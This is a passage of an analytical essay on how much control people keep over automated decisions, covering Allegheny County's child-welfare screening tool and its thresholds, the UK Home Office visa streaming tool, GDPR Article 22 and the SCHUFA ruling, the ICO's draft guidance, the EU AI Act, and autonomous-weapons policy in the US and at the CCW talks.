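
The county's other threshold has changed. At first, a call qualified for the low-risk protocol if no child scored above 10 and all were at least 12 years old. In late August 2019, county policymakers approved a wider definition, which took effect on 26 October. A call now qualifies if no child scores above 12 and all are at least seven years old.

Under the old definition of low risk, a screener decided without any recommendation when a family had a nine-year-old who scored 11. Under the new definition, the default was to dismiss the case. Vaithianathan and colleagues put the low-risk group at 4% of all referrals under the old definition. Under the new one, it contained about 9% of the children in Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's discretionary cases, so the two figures are not quite comparable.

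The county's research review, Allegheny County DHS (2024), describes changes in these policies as "driven by leadership", with input from frontline staff and its own analyses of the data. So the developers supply the scores, and the county's leaders decide what to do with them.

Within 180 days, about four of the 1,402 low-risk children whose cases screeners dismissed had been removed from home, or 0.3%. The rate before the tool was similar, at about ten in 2,668. But these figures capture harm only if someone reports the family again and the county acts on the report, so a dismissed child whose harm goes unnoticed counts as a good outcome. The evaluation also covers the whole package of changes and does not isolate the effect of moving from 10 to 12, or from age 12 to age seven.

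One rule in the same agency settled cases without anyone's judgment or a risk score. Until March 2019, if an investigation reached its sixtieth day, the county automatically accepted the family for services and opened a case. After a change in state policy, it automatically declined to open one. The county's acceptance rate fell noticeably soon afterwards. Only about one investigation in 200 in the discretionary group took that long, but for those families the default mattered more than any threshold on the tool's scale.

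### What the public could find out

The county has published far more about its tool than most organisations publish about such tools. Anyone can read how the developers built each version, which variables they used, what the thresholds were and what outside evaluators found. A determined parent could learn from these documents that 18 was the important number, but not what her own family scored.

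The published rules are inconsistent about some families. Vaithianathan and colleagues define the high-risk protocol as covering households with a child aged 16 or younger, but the message they reproduce from the screener's display refers to children under 16, and the county's 2024 review also says "younger than 16". A household whose only child is 16 and scores 19 therefore falls under the protocol by the first definition but not by the other two.

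The county's web pages have not always described the tool precisely. An older version of Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* states that calls with the highest scores "must be investigated", which overstates how much the tool decides because a supervisor can overrule it. The current version describes the tool as supporting professional judgment but mentions no threshold, so readers would not learn that the highest-scoring calls are investigated by default.

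Screeners also lacked information, and in interviews cited by the 2024 review, they did not know which data went into the score or how much weight each item had. Some reran the tool with slightly different data to find out. Some felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. The county says the overall evidence shows that staff use the tool prudently, and its figures on overrides support this. But the interviews suggest that some staff followed a flag for reasons that had little to do with the child.

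### When the scores were wrong

After the county introduced the tool, some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, so screeners saw scores that differed from the ones the model should have produced. Most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared both versions with the screeners' decisions to see whether screeners noticed the tool's mistakes. Researchers could not have run this as an experiment, because it would have meant deliberately misleading screeners about children who might be in danger.

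Screeners investigated 66% of the flagged calls. They investigated only 57% of the calls flagged by mistake, whose correct scores were below the threshold, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss any flagged call.

Screeners were much better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The results supported their judgment, since more than half of the investigations of underestimated calls led to services, compared with 15% of the other investigations in that range. Screeners investigated calls that should have had a flag at nearly the same rate whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

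De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that screeners corrected overestimated scores outside the highest band. In that band, more than half of the wrongly flagged families were still investigated. Some of them may have needed an investigation anyway, since a family can need help without scoring 18. The figure therefore doesn't show how many investigations the false flags caused.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the screeners still had the original records and the caller's account, so they could see facts that the faulty queries had turned into zeros. They think it also helped that the screeners had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is an open question whether people who join later and have always worked with a score would do as well.

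This is good evidence for giving people real discretion, but much weaker evidence for deferral. Screeners investigated around 30% of the calls with the lowest displayed scores. If a deferral system had dismissed those calls automatically, nobody would have caught the underestimated cases among them.

### Choices that determine who scores 18

A threshold of 18 selects different families depending on how the developers calculate the score. In *The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group used county data and the model's weights to examine several choices in that calculation. They argue that such choices are policy decisions, although developers tend to present them as technical ones. Their opening example is another threshold, the cut-off that the tool's creators used for selecting variables. In a footnote to the first report, the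 creators called this cut-off "rather arbitrary" and said they had found it by trial and error.

The rule that one child's score counts for the whole household is a choice of this kind. The auditors imagine a call about a five-year-old whose siblings are 10 and 15. The three children score 5, 10 and 18, from youngest to oldest. The county could show the screener all three scores, or just the score of 5. Its actual rule labels the whole family high-risk because of the 15-year-old's score. In the auditors' data, this rule labels 33% of households with at least one Black member as high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. Household size does not explain the gap, because Black households also had higher average scores than other households of the same size.

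The choice of variables also mattered. A family could score up to three points higher if the alleged perpetrator had used the county's behavioural health services, even when all the model's other variables were the same. Three points could move a family from 15, where the screener has full discretion, to 18. People who pay for private treatment probably don't appear in these records, so two parents with the same illness could receive different scores because one relied on a public service.

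Removing such variables would have reduced accuracy only slightly by the developers' main measure, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was later removed from home above one who was not. Without the juvenile probation data, this probability fell from 0.739 to 0.737, while the share of families with such a history who counted as high-risk fell by more than 10%. A change that barely affects accuracy can therefore determine whether a particular family falls above the threshold.

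The model predicts whether courts and the county will remove a child from home, not whether the child is neglected. If officials have removed some children too readily, the model will learn to flag families like theirs. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledged this concern and checked the scores against hospital records. The odds of a later hospital visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high for high-risk children as for the rest. The ratio was 1.89 for non-Black children and 1.41 for Black children, so the high-risk flag was less good at identifying injured children among Black children, who received it more often.

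The county replies that racial gaps have narrowed since it adopted the tool. Its 2024 review cites a study in which, among the highest-risk referrals, the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. This is compatible with the auditors' findings because the county's figure compares children with similar scores, while the auditors examined who gets a high score.

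The difference shows up clearly in Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's results. After they adjusted for risk group and other characteristics, the gap in investigation rates fell from 5.0 points to 3.4. Without adjustment, it doubled:

| | White children investigated | Black children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any tool | 42.2% | 49.0% | 6.7 points |
| With the tool | 43.2% | 56.6% | 13.5 points |

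Screeners may well have begun to treat similar children more alike even as the flag brought more Black families into contact with the county. The unadjusted figures do not show that the tool caused the wider gap, because the families reported to the county also changed between the two periods. But an owner who sees only the adjusted figures has already accepted that the risk groups sort people fairly, which the auditors dispute.

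### The British visa tool

The British Home Office ran a triage system whose rules were much harder to examine. It had used what it called a streaming tool since at least 2015, according to Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020). The tool graded visa applications red, amber or green, and a human assessor then examined each one, as in Allegheny (Civil Service World, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*).

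The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a British campaign group, challenged the tool in court with the help of Foxglove, a legal non-profit. The most detailed account of what a grade meant comes from the Council's barristers, in Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). According to this account, people who held "suspect" nationalities received higher risk scores, and officials scrutinised their applications intensively, approached them with more scepticism and took longer over them.

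According to Computer Weekly, the Home Office admitted that it had a list of countries whose citizens were more likely to count as a risk, but it did not publish the list. Applicants therefore could not check whether their nationality was on it. The auditors recalculated Allegheny's scores under different rules, but outsiders could not do the same with the Home Office's grades, so challenges to the tool had to go through lawyers.

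Computer Weekly also quotes a critic who blamed "racist feedback loops". Closer scrutiny could produce such a loop. Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two countries apply, and that 100 applications in each group contain grounds for refusal. Officials grade the first country red and find 80 of those 100 applications. They grade the second green, check less carefully and find 40.

| | Applications | Real problems | Refusals | Refusal rate |
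|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red country | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 8% |
| Green country | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 4% |

If the department then uses refusal rates to decide which countries are risky, the red country will look twice as risky as the green one and stay red. A person made every refusal in the example, and each was correct. The process is unfair because 60 people from the green country received visas despite the same kinds of problem, compared with 20 from the red country. An assessor who sees one application at a time cannot notice this. If a red grade also makes officials suspicious enough to refuse some honest applicants, those refusals will make the country look even riskier.

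The challengers argued that the tool was irrational and discriminated unlawfully under the Equality Act 2010 (UK Human Rights Blog, *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review*, 2020). On 3 August 2020, government lawyers wrote to Foxglove that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process. The suspension took effect four days later, after the Home Office had used the tool for at least five years.

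According to the letter, the home secretary would consider the points about unconscious bias and the use of nationality, but the redesign did not mean she accepted the allegations. The Home Office planned to finish the redesign by 30 October and to assess how the interim process affected equality and data protection. It withdrew the tool before the court decided the challenge, so the court did not rule on whether a government may use nationality in this way to choose whose application gets a closer look.

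## Where law and weapons policy locate the decision

When campaigners challenged the British visa tool, the Home Office said the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them", as Palmiotto reports in *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024). If that is right, a tool that only allocates cases makes no legal decisions, however much its owner affects the outcomes. No court ruled on this argument.

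The law most likely to test it is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

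### People whom the human input never reaches

In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) raise five complications for applying Article 22 to decisions made in several stages. The one closest to deferral is selective automation, in which a process has adequate human input overall but some people get none of it, as happens in every deferral system. Suppose a lender's staff carefully review 700 of 10,000 loan applications and a machine decides the rest. If the test is whether people are involved in the process as a whole, they plainly are, and no applicant can rely on Article 22, but if the test is whether people are involved in each applicant's decision, the 9,300 applicants whose cases the machine decided can rely on it.

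Automated steps early in a process can also rule out later outcomes. If an employer's software picks 50 of 1,000 applicants for interview, managers can choose freely among the 50 but cannot hire any of the other 950. Similarly, the aid agency that works down a machine's ranking until the money runs out cannot help anyone ranked below that point.

Binns and Veale also ask where in a chain of steps "the decision" is, and whether its significance depends on its potential effects on anyone or only on its actual effects on a particular person. When a bank screens all its customers for fraud, most notice nothing, but a few find their accounts frozen. If only actual effects count, the bank cannot tell which customers Article 22 protects until the screening is over.

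The remaining complication is that focusing on the final step draws attention away from the earlier ones. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, considers this perhaps the most significant of the five, because earlier automated decisions shape the options of whoever makes the final decision.

Binns and Veale expect courts and regulators to struggle to find clear, fair and consistent interpretations. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, propose reading "decision" broadly enough to include recommendations and other intermediate results that lead to a particular outcome for someone. They acknowledge the objection that the word "solely" would then restrict very little. Almost any decision that a person makes with a computer's help follows some automated result.

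### When a credit score is the decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, soon had to choose between these readings in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions, much as the Home Office said of its visa tool.

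The court held that Article 22 applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", but under its preamble the term may include "a measure", and the court read the word broadly enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the probability automatically. For the third condition, the court relied on the referring German court's finding that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, too low a score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". The court concluded that if a score plays a "determining role" in lending, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

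The court reasoned that if the score were merely preparatory, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ, because it would have made no decision. The bank might have to explain, but it generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores. Companies could therefore avoid Article 22 by dividing the work, and the court did not want to leave that gap in people's protection.

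The ruling still allows credit scoring, but an agency whose scores play this role needs one of the three exceptions and has to provide the safeguards that go with it. The German court seriously doubted that German law supplied a valid authorisation, because it regulated the use of scores but not their production.

The ruling's reach is less clear, because it depends on how lenders use the score. In Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), Nathan Genicot points out that the same score could count as a decision if a bank relies on it alone but not if the bank treats it as one factor among several. The agency has to give people certain information before it processes their data, when it may not yet know how its customers will use the score. Palmiotto adds that SCHUFA was an easy case, because the evidence showed that banks exercised little discretion, and that courts will find a "determining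 role" harder to identify elsewhere.

The court also gave no figure for how strongly a lender must rely on a score, which can be measured in more than one way. Suppose a bank refuses 950 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, and its staff would have refused 700 of those 950 without any score. A low score is followed by refusal 95% of the time, but the score changed the outcome for only 25% of the applicants. The German court's finding was about how often refusals follow low scores. By that measure, the score is the decision even for the 700 people the bank would have refused anyway.

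### The British draft guidance

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended it to define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, interprets this definition in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). The ICO updated the guidance on 31 March 2026, and it was still a draft in June.

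The ICO expects a person to review each decision about someone while she can still change it, to have the authority and training to do so, and to take the relevant data into account. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks get no human involvement. On this reading, the lender cannot count its staff's review of 700 applications as human involvement in the other 9,300.

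The ICO doesn't count designing or building a system as meaningful human involvement, because design happens long before the system makes any decision about a real person and so can't directly change a specific outcome. A right to complain afterwards isn't enough either. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank sets credit limits automatically and has a person look at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO classifies those decisions as lacking meaningful human involvement.

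The ICO makes an exception for simple rules. If a business decides in advance which payment cards it takes, and a computer accepts or rejects cards accordingly, the person who set the rule has made the decision. The exception does not cover a lettings platform that analyses someone's rental history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour to decide whether she may rent an expensive property, because the system evaluates personal information and reaches a judgment about her.

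The payment-card example gives some support to the view that controlling a rule means controlling its cases, but it doesn't help most router owners. A router that sends every order for medical equipment to an analyst resembles the card rule, but one that sends every purchase scoring below 0.95 does not. Comparing a score with a number is as simple as checking the type of a card, but the score comes from an analysis of the customer's data. The Dutch student grant computer is harder to place, since people wrote all its rules but it had to work through each student's circumstances to apply them. The ICO doesn't specify how complicated a human rule can become before the system counts as making its own decision.

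For police and other law-enforcement bodies, new sections of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, let a minister specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. Parliament must approve the regulation. A government could use this power to declare a particular kind of review sufficient, whatever the ICO had advised.

### Applying these rules to a router

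Most of the table below extends what the Court of Justice wrote in SCHUFA and what the ICO wrote, since neither had deferral routers in mind. The table assumes that the outcome matters enough to count as legally significant, as a decision about a loan or a benefit does. A declined order for a £20 shirt probably wouldn't qualify.

| What happens | EU law after SCHUFA | ICO's draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
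| The machine keeps a case and refuses it | Solely automated | Solely automated |
| The machine keeps a case and grants it | Probably solely automated; SCHUFA did not address it | Solely automated |
| A reviewer decides a deferred case | Untested; depends on how strongly she relies on the machine's answer | Depends on whether her involvement is meaningful |
| The router sends a case to the machine or a person | Untested | Untested; probably a decision, but not always a significant one |

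The law is clearest about refusals that the machine makes alone. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a solely automated decision. Even if an owner has tested the router thoroughly, can change it tomorrow and accepts the blame for its mistakes, these refusals are still solely automated. She may still control them in some sense, because Article 22 determines when people are entitled to safeguards, not whether an owner has control. Good control over the router may make those safeguards easier to provide.

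The law on automated grants is less certain. Palmiotto discusses ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who don't need a visa. Under its regulation, a computer approves an application if checks against databases and risk indicators produce no hit. National officials decide the rest, so only a person may refuse, as in the rule described earlier. Palmiotto follows Veale and Binns in concluding that Article 22 covers favourable decisions as well as adverse ones, because it omits the word "adverse", which the EU's parallel law on policing includes. British law has the same difference. Its rules on automated decisions cover a benefits office that automates only its grants, but not a police force that lets a machine clear people but never act against them.

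Even when a person decides a deferred case, SCHUFA suggests that the machine's answer could itself be the decision under Article 22 if reviewers adopt it in almost all cases. High agreement is weak evidence of this when the machine and the reviewers are both usually right, but it is stronger evidence in a deferral queue, where the machine is least accurate. In the earlier batch of 10,000 cases, reviewers who judged independently would have agreed with the machine on 652 of the 1,000 cases in the lowest band. If their records showed agreement on 950, they would probably be following it. An owner can reduce the risk by hiding the machine's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own. Deferred cases that go back to the machine because the queue is full belong in the table's first two rows, regardless of what the process chart shows.

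The hardest question is whether routing a case is itself a decision, and in court the claim that router owners decide cases would depend on the answer. The ICO defines a decision as a conclusion, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence actions or engage someone's rights. A learned router's output seems to fit. It is harder to show that the output is significant, because sending a case to a reviewer does not refuse anyone anything, and in the middle band of the same batch the machine and the reviewer would have given the same answer in about 84% of cases. A router that leaves most outcomes unchanged does not have a determining role like that of SCHUFA's score.

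The argument is stronger if routing itself causes harm. A fraud flag might freeze someone's account for a week while she waits for an analyst, and the ICO says that freezing a bank account can be a significant decision. A red grade from the visa tool brought more sceptical scrutiny and a longer wait. The grade was also a judgment about the applicant, like a credit score, whereas a learned router may be comparing the machine's expected error with the reviewer's.

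The court's worry about a gap in protection also applies to routing, though less strongly. SCHUFA had information that the bank lacked, whereas a lender that runs its own router and review team has everything it needs to explain a refusal. But the lender might not have to explain why nobody looked at an application if choosing who decides is not a decision in law. One of the ICO's examples suggests that the ICO would disregard routing in ordinary cases. In that example, an employer's clocking-in system flags staff who are often late, and a manager reviews the data and decides whether to warn them. The ICO treats this as a decision with meaningful human involvement and does not discuss the flag separately.

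### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires something closer to rule-level control. Under Article 14, companies that build high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to look at every case. In principle, a benefits system that decides 93% of claims by itself can comply, even though each of those decisions is still solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

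The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. As a rule, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. The Act reserves this strict case-level control for a use in which a single false match can lead to an arrest.

The high-risk category covers credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, but the entry on credit excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so Article 14 probably wouldn't apply to the merchant's router. The high-risk duties also don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

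In November 2025, the European Commission separately proposed rewording Article 22 itself. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with the conditions under which such decisions are lawful. A company could also claim that an automated decision was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so Binns and Veale's complications would remain.

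### Judgment without manual control

Governments disagree more openly about weapons, especially about whether a commander who sets the limits of an attack controls what the weapon does within them. The United States has long held that setting the limits can be enough. The Department of Defense issued its policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive requires that weapon systems allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the international talks in Geneva, the United States explained that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it.

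On this position, a commander can exercise judgment over an attack by choosing the weapon, the area, the hours and the kind of target, without approving each target. She is closer to the cases than the merchant who sets a threshold, because she decides for a particular operation and can examine its circumstances. But a machine may still choose a target that no person has considered, and the ICO would not accept a loan decision made that way.

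The 2023 text of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* puts duties on people at several stages. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapons it covers must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Designers must make clear to trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the system's, and provide procedures for switching functions off.

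This policy is under revision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary with concerns about a rapid update, asking how the department would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing, or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Shorter testing would especially damage the American position, because a commander who won't see each target has to know beforehand how the weapon behaves. The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared on 24 July, and the 90 days ran out on 3 September.

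The Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Under the revision, practice is to move from humans initiating actions, as they do now, towards systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to a new chapter on the future of targeting, fast-moving wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official's statement and the chapter can both be true, since the official was describing present practice and the chapter concerns the future. But monitoring an action that a machine has started is different from starting it, and the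 person monitoring may have only seconds to object.

### The text from Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. For most of the past three years, their experts worked on a draft that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which appears in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025). The vague wording helped negotiators who disagreed. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the Dutch chair asked states whether "context-appropriate" allowed people to exercise control indirectly, for instance before a system selects and engages a target.

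Human Rights Watch criticised the draft in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (January 2026) for requiring human judgment and control without prohibiting systems that inherently lack them. The organisation also wanted the experts to restore a passage requiring that the weapons' effects be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for using them.

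The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September. In an automatic transcript of the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair says the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people are to exercise them. The report does not restore the missing passage. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version drops predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, along with references to the weapons' design and development. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text.

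These deletions matter most to anyone who thinks people can exercise control before the attack, since that view depends on people foreseeing and understanding what the weapon will do. Some of this remains, because the chair says that the report's risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

On the evening before adoption, the chair explained for the record the phrase "specific group of targets" in the report's description of lethal autonomous weapons. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said it means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular enemy formation. If they give the weapon only a category of targets, and the weapon determines which objects in that category to attack, it counts as autonomous. By this test, the people who approved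 one compound for Ekelhof's pilot had determined the target.

Identifying who chose the target doesn't settle whether the attack is under control. The description covers weapons based on what they can do, so an army could switch a covered weapon to a mode in which a person approves every target. If the required control always meant such approval, states could use these weapons only with their distinctive ability turned off. Several governments read the report differently. Turkey stated for the record that the report does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that its references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard. Russia calls human control important but wants each state to choose its forms and methods. Austria insists that humans must always remain in control, and complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental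 changes at the last minute.

The review conference ended early on Saturday, 21 November 2026, by agreeing that the experts should spend two years developing an international instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" in the mandate because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. The experts will recommend what legal force the instrument should have, and according to Anews a binding protocol remains possible.

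The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a treaty at once. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under such a treaty, a commander could not justify a machine's choice of a human target by citing limits she had set beforehand. She could still cite such limits to justify using a ship's defences to shoot down incoming missiles, if she could predict well enough what else the defences might fire at.
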